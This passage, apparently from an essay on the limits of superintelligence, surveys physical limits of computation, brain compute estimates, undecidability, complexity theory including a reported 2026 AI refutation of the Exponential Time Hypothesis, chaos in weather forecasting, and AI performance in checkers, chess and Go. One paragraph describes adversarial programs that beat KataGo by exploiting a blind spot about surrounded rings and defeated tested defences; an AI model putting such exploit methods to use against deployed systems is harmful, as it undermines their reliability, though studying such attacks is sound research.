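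Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* combines limits of this kind in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy for computing, the laptop would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd estimates its memory from the number of states that radiation could take in that volume, which gives about 2 × 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein bound.

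Nobody could build such a machine with known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at over 500 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in 10^10 operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second. Filling or reading a memory of just 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

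### What 20 watts could buy

Landauer's limit at room temperature is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

It is much harder to estimate how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave his estimates in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic on two numbers. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%.

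The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters. If each neuron is as simple as a unit in an artificial neural network and updates 100 times a second, the whole brain needs about 10^13 FLOP per second. A standard model of the electrical behaviour of each neuron's membrane raises this to 10^17. One team trained a deep network to imitate a single detailed neuron, and at that level of detail the brain would need 10^21.

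Counting parts can also mislead. Carlsmith points out that someone who did not understand a certain Nvidia chip and assumed one operation per transistor per clock tick would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 200,000.

To compare these figures with Landauer's limit, we also need the number of bits that an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses eight bits, and the steps in between lose a few more. Forethought also puts AI chips at roughly 10^13 FLOP per joule as of March 2025. On 20 watts, the comparison looks like this:

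| | FLOP per second | Bit erasures per second | Times below Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 | 10^14 | 70 million |
| AI chip (2025) | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 3.5 million |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10^15 | 10^16 | 700,000 |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 10^18 | 7,000 |
| Landauer's limit | 7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^21 | 1 |

The chip falls within the range for the brain. It could be 20 times as efficient or 500 times less efficient, depending on which estimate is right. These figures compare efficiency at arithmetic rather than at thinking. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* rates the brain as orders of magnitude more efficient than today's AI because it gets so much cognition out of its 20 watts. The brain rows also show what a computer would need to match the brain, but neurons may not erase bits in anything like this way.

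*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain runs close to the physical limit. It calculates that the brain can perform at most 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. At body temperature, Landauer's limit for erasing that many bits is 2.37 watts. The paper attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, only 1.26 times the limit. But 128 bits is the size of two high-precision numbers in a digital computer, and there is no evidence that neurons erase that much in each operation. If each operation erased ten bits, the same figures would put the brain at about 16 times the limit.

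### Larger computers are slower to agree with themselves

A computer can always have more parts, but as it gets larger, signals take longer to cross it. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a computer whose clock ticks a billion times a second cannot send a signal across a one-metre cabinet within one tick. In a computer as wide as the Earth, a message from one side to the other would take over 40 milliseconds.

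Brains are far from the limit set by the speed of light. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

Lloyd compares the time a signal takes to cross a computer with the time a bit takes to flip. In the ultimate laptop, each bit could flip about 10^10 times before a signal crossed the machine, so the parts would have to work largely on their own. Compressing the machine would help the parts work together but leave less memory. At the extreme, the one-kilogram machine would become a black hole in which every bit could affect every other in about the time a bit takes to flip. It would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits, and by Lloyd's estimate it would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds. Great size therefore helps with work that divides into independent parts but does little for a long chain of reasoning in which each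 step needs the result of the one before.

### What reversible computing could change

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, whose outputs determine their inputs. Such a machine could compute an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle it would recover the energy it put into each step, though it would still have to use energy to correct errors.

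The most extreme estimates depend on reversible computing. Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer, for example, could run only if almost all of its operations were reversible. If it erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Reversible circuits could save energy long before then. Conventional chips use about a million times Landauer's limit each time they switch, according to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing reversible circuits. A circuit can recover much of that energy by switching gradually. Energy use falls roughly in proportion to the slowdown, so a circuit that used a tenth of the energy would take about ten times as long. The approach suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

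Size is another obstacle. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for very large AI computers, rejects one company's reversible technology because each of its resonators is 34 micrometres across, too big for a dense chip. The study treats reversible logic as a long-term prospect.

### How much headroom remains

Estimates of how much more efficient conventional chips can become differ. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) adds up the main energy costs in an ideal processor made with CMOS, the standard technology for computer chips, and finds a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than processors at the time. A presentation from Sandia (2023), the US national laboratory, puts conventional CMOS only about ten times away from its limits. That figure is for the energy efficiency of the basic devices, so better chip designs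 might account for part of the difference.

Forethought takes the larger figure and looks further ahead. It estimates the remaining headroom in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

- **Chips:** a factor of about 100 within the current technology, and about a million in total if chips approached Landauer's limit. Reversible computing might allow more.
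- **Production:** a factor of about 100,000 on Earth. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could rise a hundredfold, and solar power could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion.
- **Software:** a factor of about 10^12, possibly more.

Multiplying these gives about 10^23 using energy captured on Earth and 10^32 using the Sun's entire output. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits.

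The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumed that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would do in about 30 years. It also assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, by extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful, human learning would be 100,000 times more efficient, which shows that at least that much improvement is possible. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method.

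Carlsmith's range for the brain could by itself shift the result by a factor of 100 in either direction. The chip figure is more reliable because it compares a measured efficiency with a known physical limit, but it also depends on the rough count of ten erasures per operation.

### More computation does not mean proportionally more intelligence

All this headroom is in computation, and nobody knows how much intelligence each tenfold increase would add. Some problems would remain unsolvable with any amount of computing, because of logical limits or chaos.

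Chess shows how little extra hardware may achieve by itself. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every possibility needs about 35 times as much computing to look one half-move further ahead. The factor of 10^11 that Forethought expects from chips and production on Earth would let such a program look only seven half-moves further. An algorithm that skips moves that cannot affect the result can look up to twice as far ahead on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain however much computing it gets, and that the breakthroughs in AI have come from searching more efficiently. Running more copies of a system would not make any one copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of them might achieve much more than one could.

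Animals also differ in how well they use their brains. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Studies described in Scientific American found that people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs and better working memory.

Computers had probably passed the brain in raw arithmetic before anyone knew how to make them match its abilities. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is above Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean human-level AI was close, because someone still had to create the software, and training a system takes far more computing than running it.

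## The limits set by logic, computational difficulty and chaos

Even the best possible software on the best possible hardware would fail at some problems. Mathematicians have proved that no method can answer every question of certain kinds. Many other problems seem to take too many steps to solve, and some predictions would require impossibly precise measurements. Humans face these limits too, so the important question is how far each one lies beyond human ability.

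### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem. The proof starts from an imaginary perfect tester and builds a program that the tester gets wrong:

1. Suppose a program H always answers correctly whether any given program halts on any given input.
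2. Write a new program D. It takes the text of a program, asks H whether that program halts when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. If H answers "halts", D runs for ever. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong.

H therefore cannot exist, however fast the computer or clever the programmer. If it did, it could settle open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, and H would report whether that program ever stops.

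Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is closely related to the halting problem. Suppose a set of axioms proved only true statements and could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it does not. A computer could then test whether any program halts by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found the one about that program. No such general test can exist, so any axioms that a computer can list, and that prove only true statements, must leave some truths about programs unproved. Gödel's second theorem adds that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.

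Neither theorem shows how complicated a question must be before it becomes unanswerable, but research on very small programs gives some idea. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its number of "states" measures the size of its program. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion machines with five states and two symbols halt on a blank tape. The slowest to halt takes 47,176,870 steps. Johannes Riebel built a machine with 745 states that halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, this machine runs for ever, but they cannot prove that it does. Since the five-state machines are settled, the smallest machine whose halting the axioms cannot settle must then have between six and 745 states.

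The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems limit machines but not people, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent axioms, a sentence that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". The axioms cannot prove it, yet a mathematician can see that it is true, so the mathematician seems to do something that no machine could.

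The mathematician can see only that the sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, and a program can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician must also know that the axioms are consistent, and people are not reliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic seemed sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. All the beliefs and habits of reasoning in a human brain would be even harder to check for consistency.

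Penrose also suggested that consciousness may depend on unknown physics that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a dissent from the widely accepted assumption that a computer could, in principle, simulate any physical process. If Penrose were right, brains might escape a limit that binds AI. But human mathematicians have shown no sign of this ability, and they needed decades and a lot of computing to deal with machines with only five states.

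### Problems that are easy to check but hard to solve

Many problems can be solved in principle but seem to take too long. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. The class P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP contains problems whose solutions an algorithm can *check* that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. Most experts believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

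The standard example is 3-SAT, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains for non-specialists. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", with at most three variables in each. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2^n of them. At a billion choices per second, trying them all for 100 variables would take 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more variables in the same time.

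Better algorithms help much more than better hardware. An algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes roughly 1.618^n steps, which for 100 variables is about 25,000 years at the same speed. That is more than a billion times faster, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly translate any NP problem into it. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore prove that P = NP. Such an algorithm could also find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls the joke that a proof of P = NP would earn all $7 million.

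If P and NP are different, every algorithm for 3-SAT must be slow on some formulas. But this limit applies only to the worst case. An algorithm might still be fast on nearly all the formulas people want to solve, and for other problems, an algorithm might quickly find a nearly optimal answer.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With just 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. The best known algorithm that works on every map takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities, and for 85,900 cities that number has almost 26,000 digits. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

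One program improved a complete route for the travelling salesman by repeatedly swapping some of its links for shorter ones. Another solved an easier version of the problem, in which the salesman can travel "half" of a road, to calculate a minimum length for any route. Adding rules to exclude these impossible half-road routes raised the minimum until it equalled the length of the real route, which proved that no shorter route existed.

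Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is less than 0.05% longer than a proven lower limit on the length of any such tour. Nobody knows the best tour, but even a superintelligence could not shorten Helsgaun's by as much as 0.05%. The ceiling here is close to what people have already achieved because they and their computers have almost solved the problem, not because the problem is too hard.

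Programs for 3-SAT and similar problems also do far better than the worst case suggests. The leading method, conflict-driven clause learning, guesses the values of some variables and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. Such programs routinely solve industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables.

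They can also fail on problems that look trivial. For example, a formula might encode the claim that 51 pigeons fit into 50 holes with at most one in each hole. A person can see by counting that this is impossible, but the basic method needs exponentially many steps to rule it out. Representing a problem differently can remove the difficulty, and finding such a representation takes intelligence rather than computing power.

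### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For decades, every known algorithm for 3-SAT took exponential time in the worst case. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi turned this experience into a conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It says that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

2^(cn) steps

in the worst case. Better algorithms might reduce c, but never below some fixed positive value. A stronger version, SETH, says that as the conditions get longer, with k variables each instead of three, the best possible algorithms get closer and closer to trying all 2^n choices.

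Researchers used these conjectures to argue that other problems were hard too, such as computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of letters into another. If SETH is true, no algorithm can be much faster than the standard one, whose running time grows with the square of the strings' length. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

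In October 2026, AI models from two companies disproved both. OpenAI announced its result in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, for any fixed k. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), with m conditions it takes

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps.

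The first factor is only a fixed power of the formula's size. In the second, the exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. The fraction shrinks very slowly. Ignoring a constant factor, it is log log n / √(log n), which is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000.

Anthropic's model found its own algorithm independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered the algorithm's core on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The algorithm also counts solutions. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

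Human researchers quickly simplified the argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof in November. Mazor and Pass said that the main ideas were theirs but that ChatGPT had been invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches. OpenAI had called its own manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis had just been refuted, were among those who agreed to study the proof.

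None of this makes 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated bound does something cleverer than trying every possibility only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a formula. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning on real problems.

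P versus NP is still open, since the new algorithms' running time grows much faster than any fixed power of n. They also give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation removes one reason for thinking that no faster algorithm for edit distance exists, but it doesn't supply one.

ETH was an unproved assumption based largely on the failure of human experts to find faster algorithms, although it had looked like a limit on every possible algorithm. A forecast that used it as a ceiling for AI would have been wrong. The halting problem is different because Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it. P ≠ NP is also unproved, although the evidence for it is stronger than it was for ETH and refuting it would take a far faster algorithm.

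Fortnow still believes that settling P versus NP will require techniques that AI won't find on its own, but has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs, but within five years it was finding the proofs itself. Fortnow now asks what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means.

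### Why the no-free-lunch theorems say little about the real world

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, random search does as well as any other search method. Wolpert proved a similar result about learning. The theorems might seem to rule out a learner that is better than others on every kind of problem, and Hoel used a looser version of them to argue against superintelligence.

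Suppose a program is given the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and has to predict the fourth, and all 16 possible sequences are equally likely. Each of the eight possible openings is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so every prediction rule is right in exactly eight of the 16 cases. A program that predicts another 1 after 1, 1, 1 does no better than one that predicts 0.

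The result depends on treating all sequences as equally likely, and almost all long sequences are pure noise. Fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits, whereas ordinary software can compress English text to about a third of its length. The problems people face are a tiny and very unusual subset of all possible problems, and a learner that expects patterns can do better than others across that subset. If the average over all possible problems were what mattered, humans could not learn better than chance either.

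The theorems do show that a learner cannot generalize from data alone. It also needs some assumption about how the cases it has not seen resemble the ones it has.

### What the evidence cannot reveal

Sometimes no safe assumption is available. Economists call this an identification problem: the data are compatible with several different answers, and collecting more data in the same way would not narrow them down. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* uses an American election poll from May 2024 as an example. Among people who responded, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Total support is

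(support among respondents × share who responded) + (support among the rest × share who did not)

and the poll contains no information about support among the rest. If none of them supported Trump, total support would be 0.7%. If all of them did, it would be 99.4%. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the same range.

Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same views as similar people who do. A weaker assumption is easier to believe but gives a wider range. If support among the two groups differed by at most five percentage points, total support would lie between about 49.5% and 59.3%, so the poll would not show whether Trump had a majority.

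The same problem affects medicine, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Suppose half of all patients choose a drug and 60% of them recover. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the drug by chance, but the outcomes of patients who drop out are missing, and a larger trial would not solve that problem.

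This limit is purely logical, so it applies to any intelligence. The paper also makes a weaker claim, that current machine learning will not handle missing data better than people do. That claim rests mainly on published machine-learning methods, which usually fill gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. An AI that can read and reason about statistics could calculate the ranges above as an economist would. It might also be better at noticing what other evidence would help, such as tax records or a follow-up survey of people who did not respond. The paper does not rule out that AI will someday find a better approach that people cannot currently imagine.

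### How chaos limits prediction

Even when scientists can observe everything relevant, they can't measure it exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at δ and grows at a rate λ will be δ × e^(λt) after time t. If Δ is the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, the forecast lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If the first measurements are 32 times more accurate than the forecast needs to be, the error can double five times, so the forecast is useful for 10 days. Each thousandfold improvement in the measurements would allow only about ten more doublings, or 20 more days. A more intelligent forecaster could get more out of the same measurements and use a better model of the atmosphere, but the length of a useful forecast would still grow only with the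 logarithm of the initial accuracy.

How much this matters depends on λ. The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors in them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). By the formula, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

For weather, even 20 extra days is too optimistic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error about a single cloud can double within an hour or so, then spread to the surrounding storm and eventually to weather systems a thousand kilometres wide. More detailed measurements confine the errors to smaller features, where they grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

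In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature scientists can measure extends forecasts by only about 63% as much as the previous halving. If the first halving added 5 days, the next three would add 3.1, 2.0 and 1.2 days. Even infinitely many halvings would add only 13.5 days in total. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

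Later studies with detailed models estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, compared with the 6.6 days given by the simple formula.

AI has improved forecasts within that horizon. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, was trained on four decades of past weather and produces a set of possible 15-day forecasts in about eight minutes. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of the measures tested. In 2025 the Centre began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one. These systems are more accurate and need much less computing power, but they do not show that anyone can forecast the weather on a particular day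 a month ahead.

One experiment suggests the horizon may be further away than two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched what the weather later did. The forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. The adjustments used knowledge of the future, so this was not real forecasting. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, errors fell by at most 21%, compared with 86% at ten days for GraphCast, so much of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one such model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Still, the two-week horizon is an estimate that nobody has proved.

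Chaos also limits prediction more than action. A pilot can land in turbulence without forecasting each gust, by measuring the plane's motion and correcting it many times a second. Averages can be predictable when details are not, so a forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any given day.

### From impossible problems to practical feats

To rule out a practical feat, one has to show that every way of achieving it would require solving an impossible problem, not just that it resembles one. This is one reason why the limits that Genewein and colleagues list yield so few predictions.

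Protein folding shows that AI can handle many practical cases of a problem that is computationally hard in general. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even in very simplified models of proteins. AlphaFold still predicts the shapes of a great many proteins well, because it does not have to deal with every possible chain. Evolution favours chains that fold quickly and dependably, and AlphaFold could learn from many thousands of known examples.

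Genewein and colleagues' examples of uncertain feats look similar. Curing ageing would require treatments that work in human bodies, but not a way to predict what every possible molecule does. Chaos might prevent a simulated brain from having the same thoughts as the original a week later, but the simulation could still think as well as the original. Restoring the pre-industrial climate would require controlling long-term averages, which does not depend on forecasting the weather years ahead.

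Restoring lost biodiversity is harder, because some of the information may no longer exist. If an extinct species left no DNA, an ASI could study its living relatives and design an animal that looked and behaved much like it. But many different genomes would fit the surviving evidence equally well, and the ASI could not work out which one the species had, however well it reasoned.

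## How far machines have passed the best humans so far

Physics and logic leave a lot of room above human ability, but that doesn't show whether a machine could make useful gains there. Tasks where people and machines compete under the same rules give more direct evidence. Games are the clearest case, because researchers have worked out what perfect play achieves in some of them.

### Games with a known ceiling

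In noughts and crosses, careful people already reach the ceiling, which is a draw. Draughts, or checkers, is much harder, with about 5 × 10^20 positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that it also ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They calculated the right result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached those positions. The calculations began in 1989. Their program, Chinook, now has a strategy that cannot lose.

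The best human player was already near this ceiling. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and 1995. Two of those losses were to Chinook in their 1992 match, which Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws. Even a perfect player would rarely beat someone who makes a losing mistake once every few years.

### Chess ratings and handicap games

In chess, machines have gone much further past people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957 and the first engine rated above every human to 2006. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in May 2014. The engine Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3792 on the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test engines against each other. By the Elo formula, with a 910-point gap, Carlsen would score about half a point in 100 games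 against it.

That calculation treats two separate rating systems as one. Elo ratings measure only differences between players who meet each other, directly or through shared opponents, and *Giraffe* (2015) notes that people and engines had played too few official games against each other to link their ratings accurately. Each engine list also sets its own zero. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. The measured rate of progress can also differ between lists. Rebel 13 (2021) compared two of them and found that engines had gained 585 points since 2006 on one and 778 on the other, a gap probably caused by the lists' different treatment of draws.

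Handicap games avoid this problem because the person and the engine play each other. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match 14–2 to a version of the engine Leela that started without a knight, which players usually value at three pawns. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that in 2025 Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 to a version that started without a rook, usually valued at five pawns.

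Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The opponents were grandmasters and other titled players, who had three minutes for the whole game, plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, by 20 points to 14.

Leela needs only a second or two per move, and people playing that fast blunder. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the handicap project, expects Leela's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament in which Leela played five games without its two knights, winning one, drawing three and losing one. Its performance rating was only 1743, roughly that of a decent club player, though five games are a tiny sample. These versions of Leela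 also avoid exchanging pieces and prefer moves that are hard to answer, so the matches measure skill at beating people as well as at chess.

Another way to handicap a chess engine is to give it less time. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on a desktop computer, would be an even match for the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

### How close engines are to perfect chess

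Chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, far too many for anyone to solve the game the way Schaeffer solved draughts. *Fairer Chess* (2021) notes that nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position.

The number of draws in correspondence chess suggests that White cannot force a win. Players have days for each move, and most of the best players use engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in a draw. Weaker players draw far less often.

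Games between engines seem to show something different. In the results listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, the final of the main engine championship had 81 draws in 100 games in the winter of 2018–19, but only 36 in 2026. The organisers caused much of this fall by starting games from openings that already favour one side, with each engine playing both sides in turn. From an even start, nearly every game would be a draw and nobody could tell which engine was better. Outside the championship, Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that Stockfish 18 drew 62% and lost 5% of 27,000 games against other strong engines.

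If chess is a draw, a perfect player may not have much of a rating advantage over today's engines. If an engine played it 100 times from even positions, drawing 95 games and losing five, the perfect player would score 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo points. The lead could be much larger from positions where a single mistake decides the game. This is one reason guesses vary so widely. The forum thread *Perfect chess engine elo (32 men TB)* (2020) discusses the idea that perfect play is within 200 points of Stockfish, while a contributor to another thread, *Perfect play*, thinks 2,000 to 3,000 points is more reasonable.

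A player could also be perfect, in that it never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and still be bad at beating people. If it chose at random among the moves that keep a draw, many weak opponents would manage to draw against it. The highest possible rating would belong to a player that also knew which safe moves its opponent would find hardest to answer.

Chess engines' endgame play can be compared directly with perfect play, because computers have worked out the right result for every position with up to seven pieces. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested both engines on millions of positions with three to five pieces. Without looking ahead, Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela spoiled 1.32% and 1.07%. A search of just 400 positions per move removed many of these errors. The researchers had set both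 engines below full strength, to a rating of 2850, which is about the level of the human champion.

Chess engines are still improving. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points on Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. So machines are far above the best humans at chess but still below the ceiling, which may be fairly close for games that start from an even position.

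### Go programs and their blind spot

In Go, AI passed the best humans later but just as decisively. On Google DeepMind's own rating scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had 3,739 points. The version that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 had 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 that October. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the year programs overtook people.

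Go players often measure strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won. Players commonly estimate that the best programs could give top professionals two or three stones. Before programs were strong, professionals used to guess that they would need three or four against a perfect opponent. Nobody can check that guess, but if it was right, the best programs are close to perfect play.

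Human Go players have improved too, so generations of intense competition had not brought them to the limit of human ability. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves and found that their quality had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. The essayist Henrik Karlsson links a change in how professionals play to Leela Zero, an open-source program that let players study its reasoning.

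Superhuman Go programs also have a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can easily beat the attacker. It lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

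An online post, *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, suggests a separate stage of progress in which an AI beats everyone in normal play, but people can still win by looking for its weaknesses. Chess engines have passed this stage. A system in it can be far above the human range on average but below an amateur in its worst case, which matters for any definition of ASI that requires reliable performance.

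### How long AI took to cross the human range

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky puts the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible superintelligences, because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design. He argues that the two seem to be at opposite ends of the scale because we mostly deal with other humans. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram of this scale, he objected that Einstein should be much higher on it.

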